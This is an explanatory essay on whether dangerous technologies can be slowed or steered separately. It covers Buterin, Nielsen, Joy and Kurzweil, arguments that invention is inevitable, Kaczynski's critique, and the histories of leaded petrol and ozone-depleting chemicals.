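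In 2025 Buterin also accepted that AI might need to be slowed. Critics of his first essay had argued that there was no time to build all these defences if extremely capable AI was only a few years away, and he found this their most compelling objection. He would prefer to make people who use, supply or develop AI pay for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would require industrial AI chips to receive fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. Those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding their signatures. He regards this as a way to buy time for better defences, so he disagrees with supporters of targeted slowing mainly about when a delay is necessary.

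### Shields that can help an attacker

Nielsen likes the aim of differential technological development but doubts that the category is clear enough to guide funding. His examples include technologies that thoughtful people confidently classify in opposite ways:

| Technology | Why it looks protective | Why it looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Missile shield | It stops incoming warheads | A country that fears no retaliation may strike first |
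| Nuclear forces that can survive an attack | They discourage anyone from striking first | They can destroy another country |
| Vaccine | It prevents disease | An attacker can vaccinate its own side and withhold the vaccine from others |
| Altering the climate on purpose | It may reduce global warming | It may disrupt the rains that farmers depend on |

He thinks vaccines are protective on the whole but finds the nuclear examples far from clear. When President Reagan proposed a missile shield in the 1980s, many analysts feared that it would make nuclear war more likely, even though the shield would only have shot down missiles.

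Buterin replies that people also disagree about what counts as freedom, and that unclear cases at the edges don't make a principle useless. That is a good answer for things like air filters, but Nielsen's complaint is that the unclear cases are often the ones for which people need the principle. People don't need a theory to see that fireproof building materials are a good idea. They introduced the idea of differential development to judge new technologies over the long run, when they are hardest to classify.

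Whether a technology protects people can depend on who has it. If only one country has a missile shield or a vaccine, it can attack with less fear of the consequences. A vaccine that everyone has gives nobody that advantage, which supports Buterin's preference for defences that are open to all. However, if both sides had perfect missile shields, they might be safer from nuclear weapons but more willing to fight other kinds of war.

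Nielsen's most striking example is that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies especially worth having early. Bostrom reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could advise governments and speed up defences against self-replicating machines. Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on it protective, and suggests that opinion changed partly because people in 2002 talked more about tiny machines than about AI. Bostrom also listed surveillance as reducing risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

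Bostrom may still have been right in 2002, and Nielsen finds it plausible that people may need superintelligence to develop enough protection. But Bostrom named the approach, and many now consider the technology at the top of his list the greatest danger, which gives funders good reason to be humble. Nielsen recommends that they regularly ask independent people with different views to judge each project.

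He also points out that the approach assumes "the cure for technology is more technology", as optimists like Andreessen do. Even when this works, it gives more power to the people who build and understand technology, and others may not want that. The objection applies more to Sandberg's version than to Bostrom's original, which included delaying dangerous technologies and recommended peace and international cooperation. But it is a fair warning to anyone who would fund a better vaccine without asking whether the dangerous experiment is necessary.

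### When people can see far enough ahead

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects any attempt to control technology. While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Refrigerants are a difficult case for the view that protective technologies should come first. Early refrigerators often used ammonia, which is poisonous. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer for people in the kitchen. A careful funder in 1930 would probably have classed chlorofluorocarbons as a substitute technology and sped up their development. Chemists discovered only decades later that they could destroy the ozone layer, and by then people were using them all over the world.

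Experts have made mistakes in the other direction too. In the 1960s officials told the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg tells this story against his own approach, but he concludes that foresight is unreliable, not impossible. He expects it to work better under three conditions:

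- **The danger comes from a defining feature of the technology.** Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so physicists could foresee that a nuclear bomb would be unusually destructive. Biologists can likewise foresee that making a virus more contagious could lead to a terrible accident.
- **The technology improves in small steps.** The cost of reading DNA has fallen steadily, so people can predict that it will become almost impossible to keep one's genes private.
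- **The technology spreads slowly or unevenly.** The first users then reveal the problems while most people are still unaffected, as happened with cars.

The last condition relies on trial and error, so the most useful condition for existential risks is that the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology.

People must also foresee whether the protection will work. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the protection acts directly on the problem, when people agree on how to judge its success, and when it improves on something that already exists. Quantum-safe encryption does well on all three counts, while general-purpose technologies do badly because they have so many indirect effects.

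AI alignment is a harder case. Sandberg considers it an obvious priority, because disaster seems likely if very powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. But researchers have no agreed test for success, and Nielsen argues that some of their work has plausibly sped up advances in AI capabilities.

The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that people may learn about a harm too late to change course. Protective technologies can help, because a good substitute makes a harmful technology easier to abandon. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the approach can still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely. Solar panels have replaced some coal power stations, and this didn't require anyone to predict global warming when the first stations opened more than a century earlier. But this works only for harms that leave people enough time to invent a substitute.

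## The view that technologies are too intertwined to steer separately

Targeted slowing and differential technological development both assume that people can change the pace of one technology without changing the pace of the others. Some people deny this because they think dangerous and useful technologies have so much in common that slowing one will slow the other. Their proposed responses range from speeding everything up to destroying industrial society.

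### Joy and Kurzweil

The best-known exchange on this question took place in 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried most about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules). Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a tiny robot might copy itself, so a single accident could spread across the world. Joy also expected that small groups would be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas a nuclear bomb requires rare materials.

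He doubted that defences would arrive in time and thought developing them would be about as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy recognized that the main difficulty was separating military from commercial uses. Governments had done this reasonably well with nuclear technology, and instruments could detect a bomb test. The new technologies don't divide as neatly, and private companies were developing nearly all of them. Inspectors would have to check companies as they would for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, and companies would resist revealing trade secrets. Joy thought such inspections would be hard but not impossible.

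The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent robots had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedy. Nanotechnology, he argued, results from engineers throughout industry making things smaller, through "myriad projects with diverse goals", so a government cannot cancel it as it would a single project. The biological techniques that researchers use to treat cancer could also produce a terrible pathogen. Kurzweil thought that a ban on any field so broad would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

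But Kurzweil did not reject relinquishment altogether. He supported a "fine-grained" version, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines would need instructions from a secure central computer, so that none could multiply on its own. He wrote that he and Joy differed only over how large a piece of technology people could and should give up. He therefore accepted that people can separate some dangerous technologies from useful ones, as long as the pieces are small enough.

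### What "intertwined" can mean

People who call technologies intertwined may be making any of four claims:

- Dangerous and useful technologies rest on the same knowledge or equipment.
- Inventors make new technologies out of older ones.
- Companies and countries need new technology to keep up with their rivals.
- Somebody will invent everything important eventually, whatever anyone else decides.

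Shared knowledge is the easiest to demonstrate. The Haber-Bosch process turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which factories can turn into fertilizer or explosives. Germany used it to make munitions during the First World War. Technologies like this are called dual-use. Von Neumann expected weather control to be another example, since anyone who learned to improve the weather would also learn to use it as a weapon.

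The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the claim about older inventions in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every technology combines earlier ones, as a jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak illustrated this with a computer program that joined simple logic circuits at random and kept the useful combinations. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including one that could add numbers. When they stopped rewarding the simpler circuits, the program no longer found the complicated ones. Real inventors are less random, but the result suggests that targeted slowing carries a risk, because an invention that people give up as dangerous might have been a step towards a cure that nobody had thought of yet.

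The need to keep up with rivals connects technologies in a different way. Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country, and a government may also fear military defeat. Because this connection depends on people's motives, rivals could in principle agree to stop together, but no agreement could remove a physical connection such as the nitrogen in both fertilizer and explosives.

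### Whether somebody will invent everything anyway

The most careful version of this claim is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is possible. Bostrom reasons that neglected capabilities become easier to obtain as instruments and understanding improve. A technology that once required a huge programme may later need only "a tiny effort", or somebody may find another route to the same result.

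The conjecture is about capabilities, so it can be true whichever particular devices people adopt. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. Either kind would have given people the ability to keep food cold.

Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture must be true. Some possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop. People might also never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on a technology is hoping for the second exception.

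Much of the evidence for inevitability comes from simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way of making aluminium. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions in 1922. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), he suggested that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation.

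A list of coincidences cannot show how common they are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to measure this:

- In 1966, 1.2 per cent of nearly 2,000 scientists surveyed reported that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.
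- Biologists who work out the structures of proteins record their results in a database before publishing them. About 2.9 per cent of the proteins had more than one team working independently.
- Patent officials had to decide which of two inventors came first for about 0.02 per cent of successful US patent applications.

These figures suggest that simultaneous discovery is rare. If a scientist abandons an ordinary idea, and somebody else has a 2 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent.

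However, important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database received almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for twenty years. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the central ideas of human knowledge would probably develop in much the same way without any particular scientist, but that many of the more peripheral ones would not.

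Li, Lin and Wu (2025) give more support to Merton in *Is Science Inevitable?* They selected 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an older one, meaning that later scientists cited the new paper without citing the work it built on. They treated papers that had displaced the same older paper as multiple discoveries. They found that breakthroughs come in multiples, and that some older papers were displaced by far more new ones than Merton's simple model of chance predicts.

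But two papers can displace the same older work without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues, for example, treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray images before he and Crick finished their model. Another study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), shows how easily a computer can miscount. Of 80 candidate papers related to Nobel Prizes, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, while in another 30 cases the same authors had published their findings more than once.

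War is a better test because it can separate scientists who would otherwise read each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics that scientists on the two sides studied drifted further apart each year. The Cold War separated mathematicians for decades. Around its end, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had puzzled him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If the next discovery were always inevitable, American mathematicians would have done that work too.

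The atomic bomb was probably part of the main course of scientific progress. After scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, several governments started to investigate it as a weapon. A strange way to make a virus more deadly could be peripheral to that progress, so one laboratory's decision to drop the idea might delay it for decades. Even if the chance of rediscovery were 10 per cent a year, the average wait would be about ten years, which could be long enough to develop a vaccine.

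### Those who conclude that people should go ahead

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom. They believe that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, including AI that can do every human job.

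Besides simultaneous discovery, Barnett and colleagues point to civilizations that developed apart. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs also had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and cities laid out in grids. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that a society's problems often have only one efficient solution.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes this view. He points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. They had no suitable animals to pull carts, but they could have pushed wheelbarrows. He also argues that nothing forces people to develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them. The wheel example shows that a society can overlook a useful technology for centuries, but not that it can deliberately give one up while its rivals are using it.

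Barnett and colleagues make their strongest claim about technologies that give a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They admit that people have not cloned humans, but say that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago objects that a theory like this can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that any technology nobody developed wasn't useful enough. The objection is fair unless they can say in advance which technologies offer such an advantage, as they do for AI.

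Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. Death is inevitable too, and most people try to put it off. Barnett and colleagues must also argue that automation is desirable, for which they cite wealth and medical cures. They end by inviting engineers to help them "accelerate the inevitable". If hiring engineers can bring automation forward, its date isn't fixed, and other people might be able to delay it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, adds that going faster leaves society less time to adapt and prepare.

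### Those who conclude that technology cannot be reformed

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul started from a similar premise but was far more pessimistic. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is efficient, including management and propaganda as well as machines. He later argued that technical progress always brings losses as well as gains, and that its harmful effects cannot be separated from its good ones. On this view, people who promise to keep the benefits and remove the harms misunderstand technique. Ellul did not propose a programme for solving the problem he described.

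Ellul was right that many benefits come with harms, but the harms are not always permanent. Cars once ran on leaded petrol and now run without the lead. They still cause other harms, as Ellul could reply, but this only shows that technology is never harmless, which is a much weaker claim than that people cannot remove individual harms.

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He threatened more killings unless newspapers published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995). In it he argued that modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a rich economy to pay for its equipment. He inferred that nobody can get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. He also thought that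 technology steadily takes away people's freedom, and like Illich he gave the example of cities built around cars. He concluded that people must destroy the entire industrial system.

Kurzweil quoted the passage about medicine and agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled, but he disagreed with Kaczynski about whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) also argues that Kaczynski's main mistake is to count the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, although life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski wrote that people in simple societies can accept the risk of disease stoically. Moen asks why people in modern societies couldn't be equally stoic about their own troubles. Kaczynski never defends this double standard, and his case for returning to pre-industrial life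 fails without it.

His plan also conflicts with his own account of competition. He believed that groups which limit their use of technology lose out to groups that don't. Revolutionaries would therefore have to shut down industry in every country at about the same time, or the countries that kept it would dominate the rest.

### How far technologies can be separated

Kaczynski's argument about medicine is weaker than he thought, because medicine needs chemistry but not every part of it. Doctors could manage without nerve gas, for example. Dependence is also often one-way. Barnett and colleagues note that people had to learn to grind lenses before they could invent the telescope, but they could have kept making spectacles without it.

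What people lose by holding something back therefore depends on how much else relies on it. Engineered viruses show the range:

| What people hold back | What else they lose |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how genes work | Much of modern medicine |
| Machines that make DNA | Many vaccines and a lot of research |
| Experiments that make a virus more contagious | Perhaps some warning of natural pandemics |
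| The release of a dangerous virus | Nothing of value |

The restrictions near the bottom sacrifice very few benefits, but they leave more people with the means to cause a disaster. If thousands of people have the knowledge and machines to make viruses, a ban on releasing them protects the world only if all of those people obey it. When technologies are intertwined, steering them sacrifices more benefits or works less reliably, depending on where people try to do it, but it is still possible.

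The benefits and risks of AI are among the hardest to separate. A model that can reason about biology may help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be useful for practically any job. A government that slows AI in general will therefore give up many benefits. It could instead restrict narrower uses, such as answering questions about how to make pathogens, but then it has to rely on companies' safeguards.

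Governments can often regulate uses separately even when they can't separate the knowledge behind them. Water companies use chlorine to kill germs, and a treaty forbids armies to use it as a weapon. But such rules are not enough for the knowledge Joy feared because, as Bostrom argued about bans, a single breach could be fatal. Von Neumann doubted that techniques could be separated, but he did not think people were helpless, and he hoped they would make a long series of small, correct decisions about how to use them.

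The completion conjecture is also compatible with some steering. The order in which technologies arrive would still matter, and Bostrom points out that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. Barnett and colleagues deny that people can forgo a powerful technology entirely, but they concede that "delaying or regulating" its use may be possible. A delay may be enough for someone who wants ten more years to prepare a defence.

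### Why even a short delay needs broad agreement

Defenders of the view can reply that delaying a technology is almost as hard as banning it. Moen, who rejects nearly everything else in Kaczynski's argument, accepts that technological progress resembles an arms race. Joy hoped people could agree "as a species" on what to give up, and feared that an arms race would be very hard to end once begun.

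A simple calculation shows the force of this reply. Imagine ten laboratories that are all trying to develop the same dangerous technique, each with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year:

| Laboratories still working | Chance that at least one succeeds within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |

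If half of the laboratories stop, the average wait grows by less than a year. A long delay requires nearly all of them to stop, and any that continue may hire researchers from those that stopped.

But the agreement has to include only the groups that can do the work, and there may be few of them. Drago argues that few people can push AI forward, and cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to one researcher. The number of capable groups usually grows as equipment gets cheaper, though, so governments that want a delay have the best chance of getting one early. As Collingridge warned, that is also when they know least about whether they need it.

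### What follows if the view is true

If technologies were completely intertwined, a government could not slow a dangerous technology without slowing the remedies for its harms just as much, or speed up the remedies without speeding up the dangerous technology. People would have to choose between speeding up all technology and slowing it all down.

The view that technologies are too intertwined to steer separately does not settle whether to slow progress as a whole. Kurzweil and Kaczynski both held this view but came to opposite conclusions because they disagreed about whether modern life is worth having. Someone concerned mainly with survival would instead need to know whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely overall.

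The choice also depends on why steering fails. Slowing everything is still an option if steering fails because useful and dangerous technologies share knowledge or components, though it would delay the useful ones too. But if steering fails because rivals will never hold back, slowing everything is even less realistic than slowing one technology, since countries that refuse to give up a single weapon are unlikely to give up progress in general. Someone who rejects a pause on AI because China would ignore it therefore can't recommend a worldwide slowdown instead without explaining why China would accept that.

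## What ended the harms of past technologies

The case against slowing technological progress relies on the claim that further technology ended the harms of past technologies. The most commonly cited examples are leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. New technology helped end both harms, but most companies made little use of it until governments forced them to, and one substitute for lead was available before anyone sold leaded petrol.

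### Leaded petrol

Many car engines in the early 1920s knocked, meaning that some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which wasted power and could damage the engine. In December 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. He knew from his own tests that ethanol stopped it too, but drivers would have needed far more of it and no company could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the lead additive as "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead.

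People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers who made a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey died, and more than 30 others fell ill. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned of a greater danger to the public. He expected poisoning from exhaust to build up so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

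The makers suspended sales while a government committee investigated. It examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over several months and found no good reason for a ban. The committee warned that the results might be different once many more people used the fuel, and asked for further studies, but the government did not fund any. For the next forty years, industry-funded scientists did most of the research on the subject.

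Some of the first strong evidence against leaded petrol came from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, and lead from his surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. American cars released more than 90,000 tonnes of lead into the air in 1979, according to the Consilience Project. That year the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

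By then the United States had begun to remove lead from petrol, partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to install to meet new clean air laws. In 1973 the government therefore told larger filling stations to start selling unleaded petrol the following year. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol to protect people's health, and makers of the additive fought that order in court until 1976.

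Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, more than officials had expected, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. In 1985 the US government ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90 per cent within a year, and in 1996 it banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. The European Union followed in 2000 and most of sub-Saharan Africa by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

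Leaded fuel still causes harm. Some light aircraft in the United States burn it, and much of the lead from old exhaust remains in the soil. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. That figure covers lead from every source, including paint, pipes and cookware, so it does not show how many people leaded petrol killed.

Technology mattered most for detecting the harm, since nobody in 1925 could reliably measure such small amounts of lead in blood or air. It mattered less for the remedy, because refiners could prevent knock using processes they had used since the 1940s, along with other additives. One of these additives, MTBE, leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and many American states banned it. Refiners then used more ethanol, which now makes up about 10 per cent of most American petrol. A missing invention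 therefore explains little of the delay in removing lead. The harm was hard to see, the companies that profited from lead paid for most of the research on it, and for half a century no law forced them to stop selling it.

### The ozone layer

In 1928 Midgley led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that replaced ammonia. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last for decades in the air.

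In the early 1970s the scientist James Lovelock used a sensitive detector he had invented to find CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. He saw no danger in them. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops would reach the ground.

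The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The ban was fairly easy because manufacturers could use pumps or other gases, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. But companies kept increasing their use of CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics.

In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. They had measured it from the ground with a type of instrument from the 1920s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. No one had predicted the ozone hole, which forms because chemical reactions on icy clouds over Antarctica make chlorine far more destructive.

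Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They initially agreed only to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, they tightened the treaty to require rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Rich countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought little advantage. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-destroying substances.

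Ending production did not repair the damage at once, because CFCs last so long. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a release from the UN's weather agency, the WMO. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). If the Antarctic projection is right, ozone there will recover about 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

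The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about the recovery, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because the winds around Antarctica were unusually strong. It would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals were still as high as in 2000, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere.

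The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals, because governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaks of these chemicals are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. The leaks and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

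### The gases that replaced CFCs

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 global use of them was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, partly because people were buying more air conditioners. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), yearly HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion to 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

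After seven years of negotiation, governments agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to reduce HFCs as well. Each country has to cut its production and use by 80 to 85 per cent from an agreed starting level. The deadlines run from 2036 for most rich countries to 2047 for a group of developing ones that don't have to start cutting until 2028. World production peaked in 2023. Of the treaty's 198 members, 175 have ratified the Kigali amendment. The Ozone Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

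HFCs created a smaller problem than the one they helped solve, though critics of technological fixes can fairly point out that they did create a new one. CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and a kilogram of the most common CFC refrigerant causes several times as much warming as a kilogram of the HFC that usually replaced it. The Montreal Protocol therefore helped the climate even before the Kigali Amendment. Some of the newest refrigerants cause little warming but break down into a very long-lasting acid that now turns up in rain, so more substitutions may follow.

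### Whether the substitute or the law came first

If technology alone ended these harms, companies should have switched once they had a good substitute, and a harm with an early substitute should have ended sooner. The dates suggest otherwise:

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | About 1930 |
| Warning of danger to the public | 1925 | 1974 |
| First lasting US limits | 1973 | 1978 |
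| End of nearly all legal sales or production | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to first US limits | 48 | 4 |
| Years from warning to the end | 96 | 36 |

Governments acted much faster on CFCs than on leaded petrol, even though lead in petrol had a known substitute from the beginning and CFCs in refrigerators had no equally safe and cheap substitute in 1974. One reason is that universities and public agencies did much of the research on ozone. CFCs also had only a few large producers, which made the negotiations easier.

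Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans came before the law, but most of those for refrigeration came only after a law was in prospect. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for alternatives in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, with negotiations under way, it resumed the work and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, which the Montreal Protocol then created. Electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water and that others didn't need cleaning.

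Optimists are right that technology made the treaty easier. Governments would have hesitated to ban CFCs if the only alternative had been to let food and vaccines spoil, and they agreed to end production completely only after substitutes looked practical. Law and invention reinforced each other, as they did with smog. But because other people suffered most of the harm, companies that sold a harmful product usually had no reason to replace it until a law, a lawsuit or angry customers gave them one.

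The second premise of the case against slowing is therefore only partly true of its best examples. In both cases, further technology was necessary to detect the harm, and for some uses to remedy it, but it was not sufficient.

### Harms that nobody has ended

Leaded petrol and CFCs are two of the greatest successes in environmental policy. Other harms have turned out less well:

| Harm | What has reduced it | What remains |
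|---|---|---|
| Sulphur pollution | Cleaner fuel, equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, and legal limits | Many coal power stations, especially in India, lack the equipment |
| Antibiotic resistance | New drugs, vaccines, hygiene and more careful prescribing | Over a million deaths a year |
| Long-lived fluorinated chemicals (PFAS) | Bans on a few of them, and filters for drinking water | Thousands of others, and no affordable way to clean the environment |
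| Carbon dioxide | Clean energy, efficiency, and taxes or limits on emissions | World emissions near their highest level ever |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, and perhaps deterrence | About 12,000 warheads |

PFAS are more like CFCs than anything else in the table. Manufacturers use them in nonstick pans, waterproof fabrics and firefighting foam because their carbon-fluorine bonds are extremely strong, which is also why they hardly break down in nature. The Consilience Project notes that they now fall in rain even in the most remote places. When regulators restricted the best-known PFAS, some companies switched to similar chemicals that also last a very long time.

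### When a technological fix works

The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson offered a way to predict which problems technology can fix. In an opinion piece in Nature in 2008, they proposed three rules for officials who decide what research to fund, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes. In plainer words, a technological fix is most likely to work under these conditions:

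1. **It acts directly on the cause.** The technology itself does most of what solves the problem, so it works in much the same way wherever people use it.
2. **People can agree on whether it works.** There is a clear measure of success that few of them dispute.
3. **It builds on something that already works.** Researchers can improve an existing technology and don't have to invent a new one.

Sandberg uses much the same conditions to judge whether people can foresee that a protective technology will work. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill recounts Sarewitz and Nelson's own example, which compares vaccinating children with teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but they have improved vaccination much more. A vaccine protects a child in almost any clinic, and doctors can count the cases it prevents. How well a teaching method works depends on the teacher,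 the child and the school, and experts still argue about which methods are best.

Removing sulphur dioxide from power station smoke meets all three conditions. The equipment takes the gas out directly, anyone with the right instrument can measure the result, and engineers have been improving the process since the 1930s. Yet many power stations still don't have the equipment, because their owners would bear the cost while people downwind would get most of the benefit. Ethanol also met the conditions as a replacement for lead. Meeting the conditions indicates whether a fix would work if people used it, but not whether anyone will use it.

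A new antibiotic also does well by these standards if the aim is to cure one patient. It kills the bacteria directly, and the patient gets better. But bacteria evolve resistance to new drugs just as they did to old ones. Doctors can slow this by saving a new drug for emergencies, but then its maker sells little of it and has less reason to develop the next one.

Filters meet the conditions for PFAS in tap water, but not in the oceans and soil. PFAS also have no single replacement, because frying pans, raincoats and firefighting foam each need a different one. Experts disagree about how many of the thousands of PFAS are dangerous.

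Carbon dioxide is a mixed case. Solar panels meet the conditions for electricity, but steel, farming and air travel are harder. Many countries have cut emissions while their economies grew. Sarewitz and Nelson themselves thought that machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air were a promising fix, because they remove the cause of the problem and people can measure how much they remove. But the machines are very expensive and have removed only a tiny amount so far, so the third condition seems to have been the important one.

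Nuclear weapons are the least suited to a technological fix, because no device acts directly on what leaders decide. People can't agree whether the hydrogen bomb, Weinberg's fix for war, has worked, since nobody knows how many wars there would have been without it. Missile shields act more directly, by intercepting warheads, but no country has one that could stop a large attack.

The conditions give some hope about engineered pathogens. Cleaning indoor air would remove many viruses, regardless of their origin, and engineers can improve existing filters. A vaccine works less reliably against an attacker, who could change the virus to avoid it.

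### How far past success can predict future success

Even if every past harm had been repaired, that would be only partial evidence about whether new ones will be. One problem is that people chose leaded petrol and the ozone layer as examples after they knew how those cases ended. To find out how often technology's harms get repaired, someone would have to list harms when scientists first warned of them, include those that turned out to be false alarms, and follow them all for decades. The Consilience Project believes that governments have failed to ban the vast majority of harmful chemicals, but it doesn't provide such a list either.

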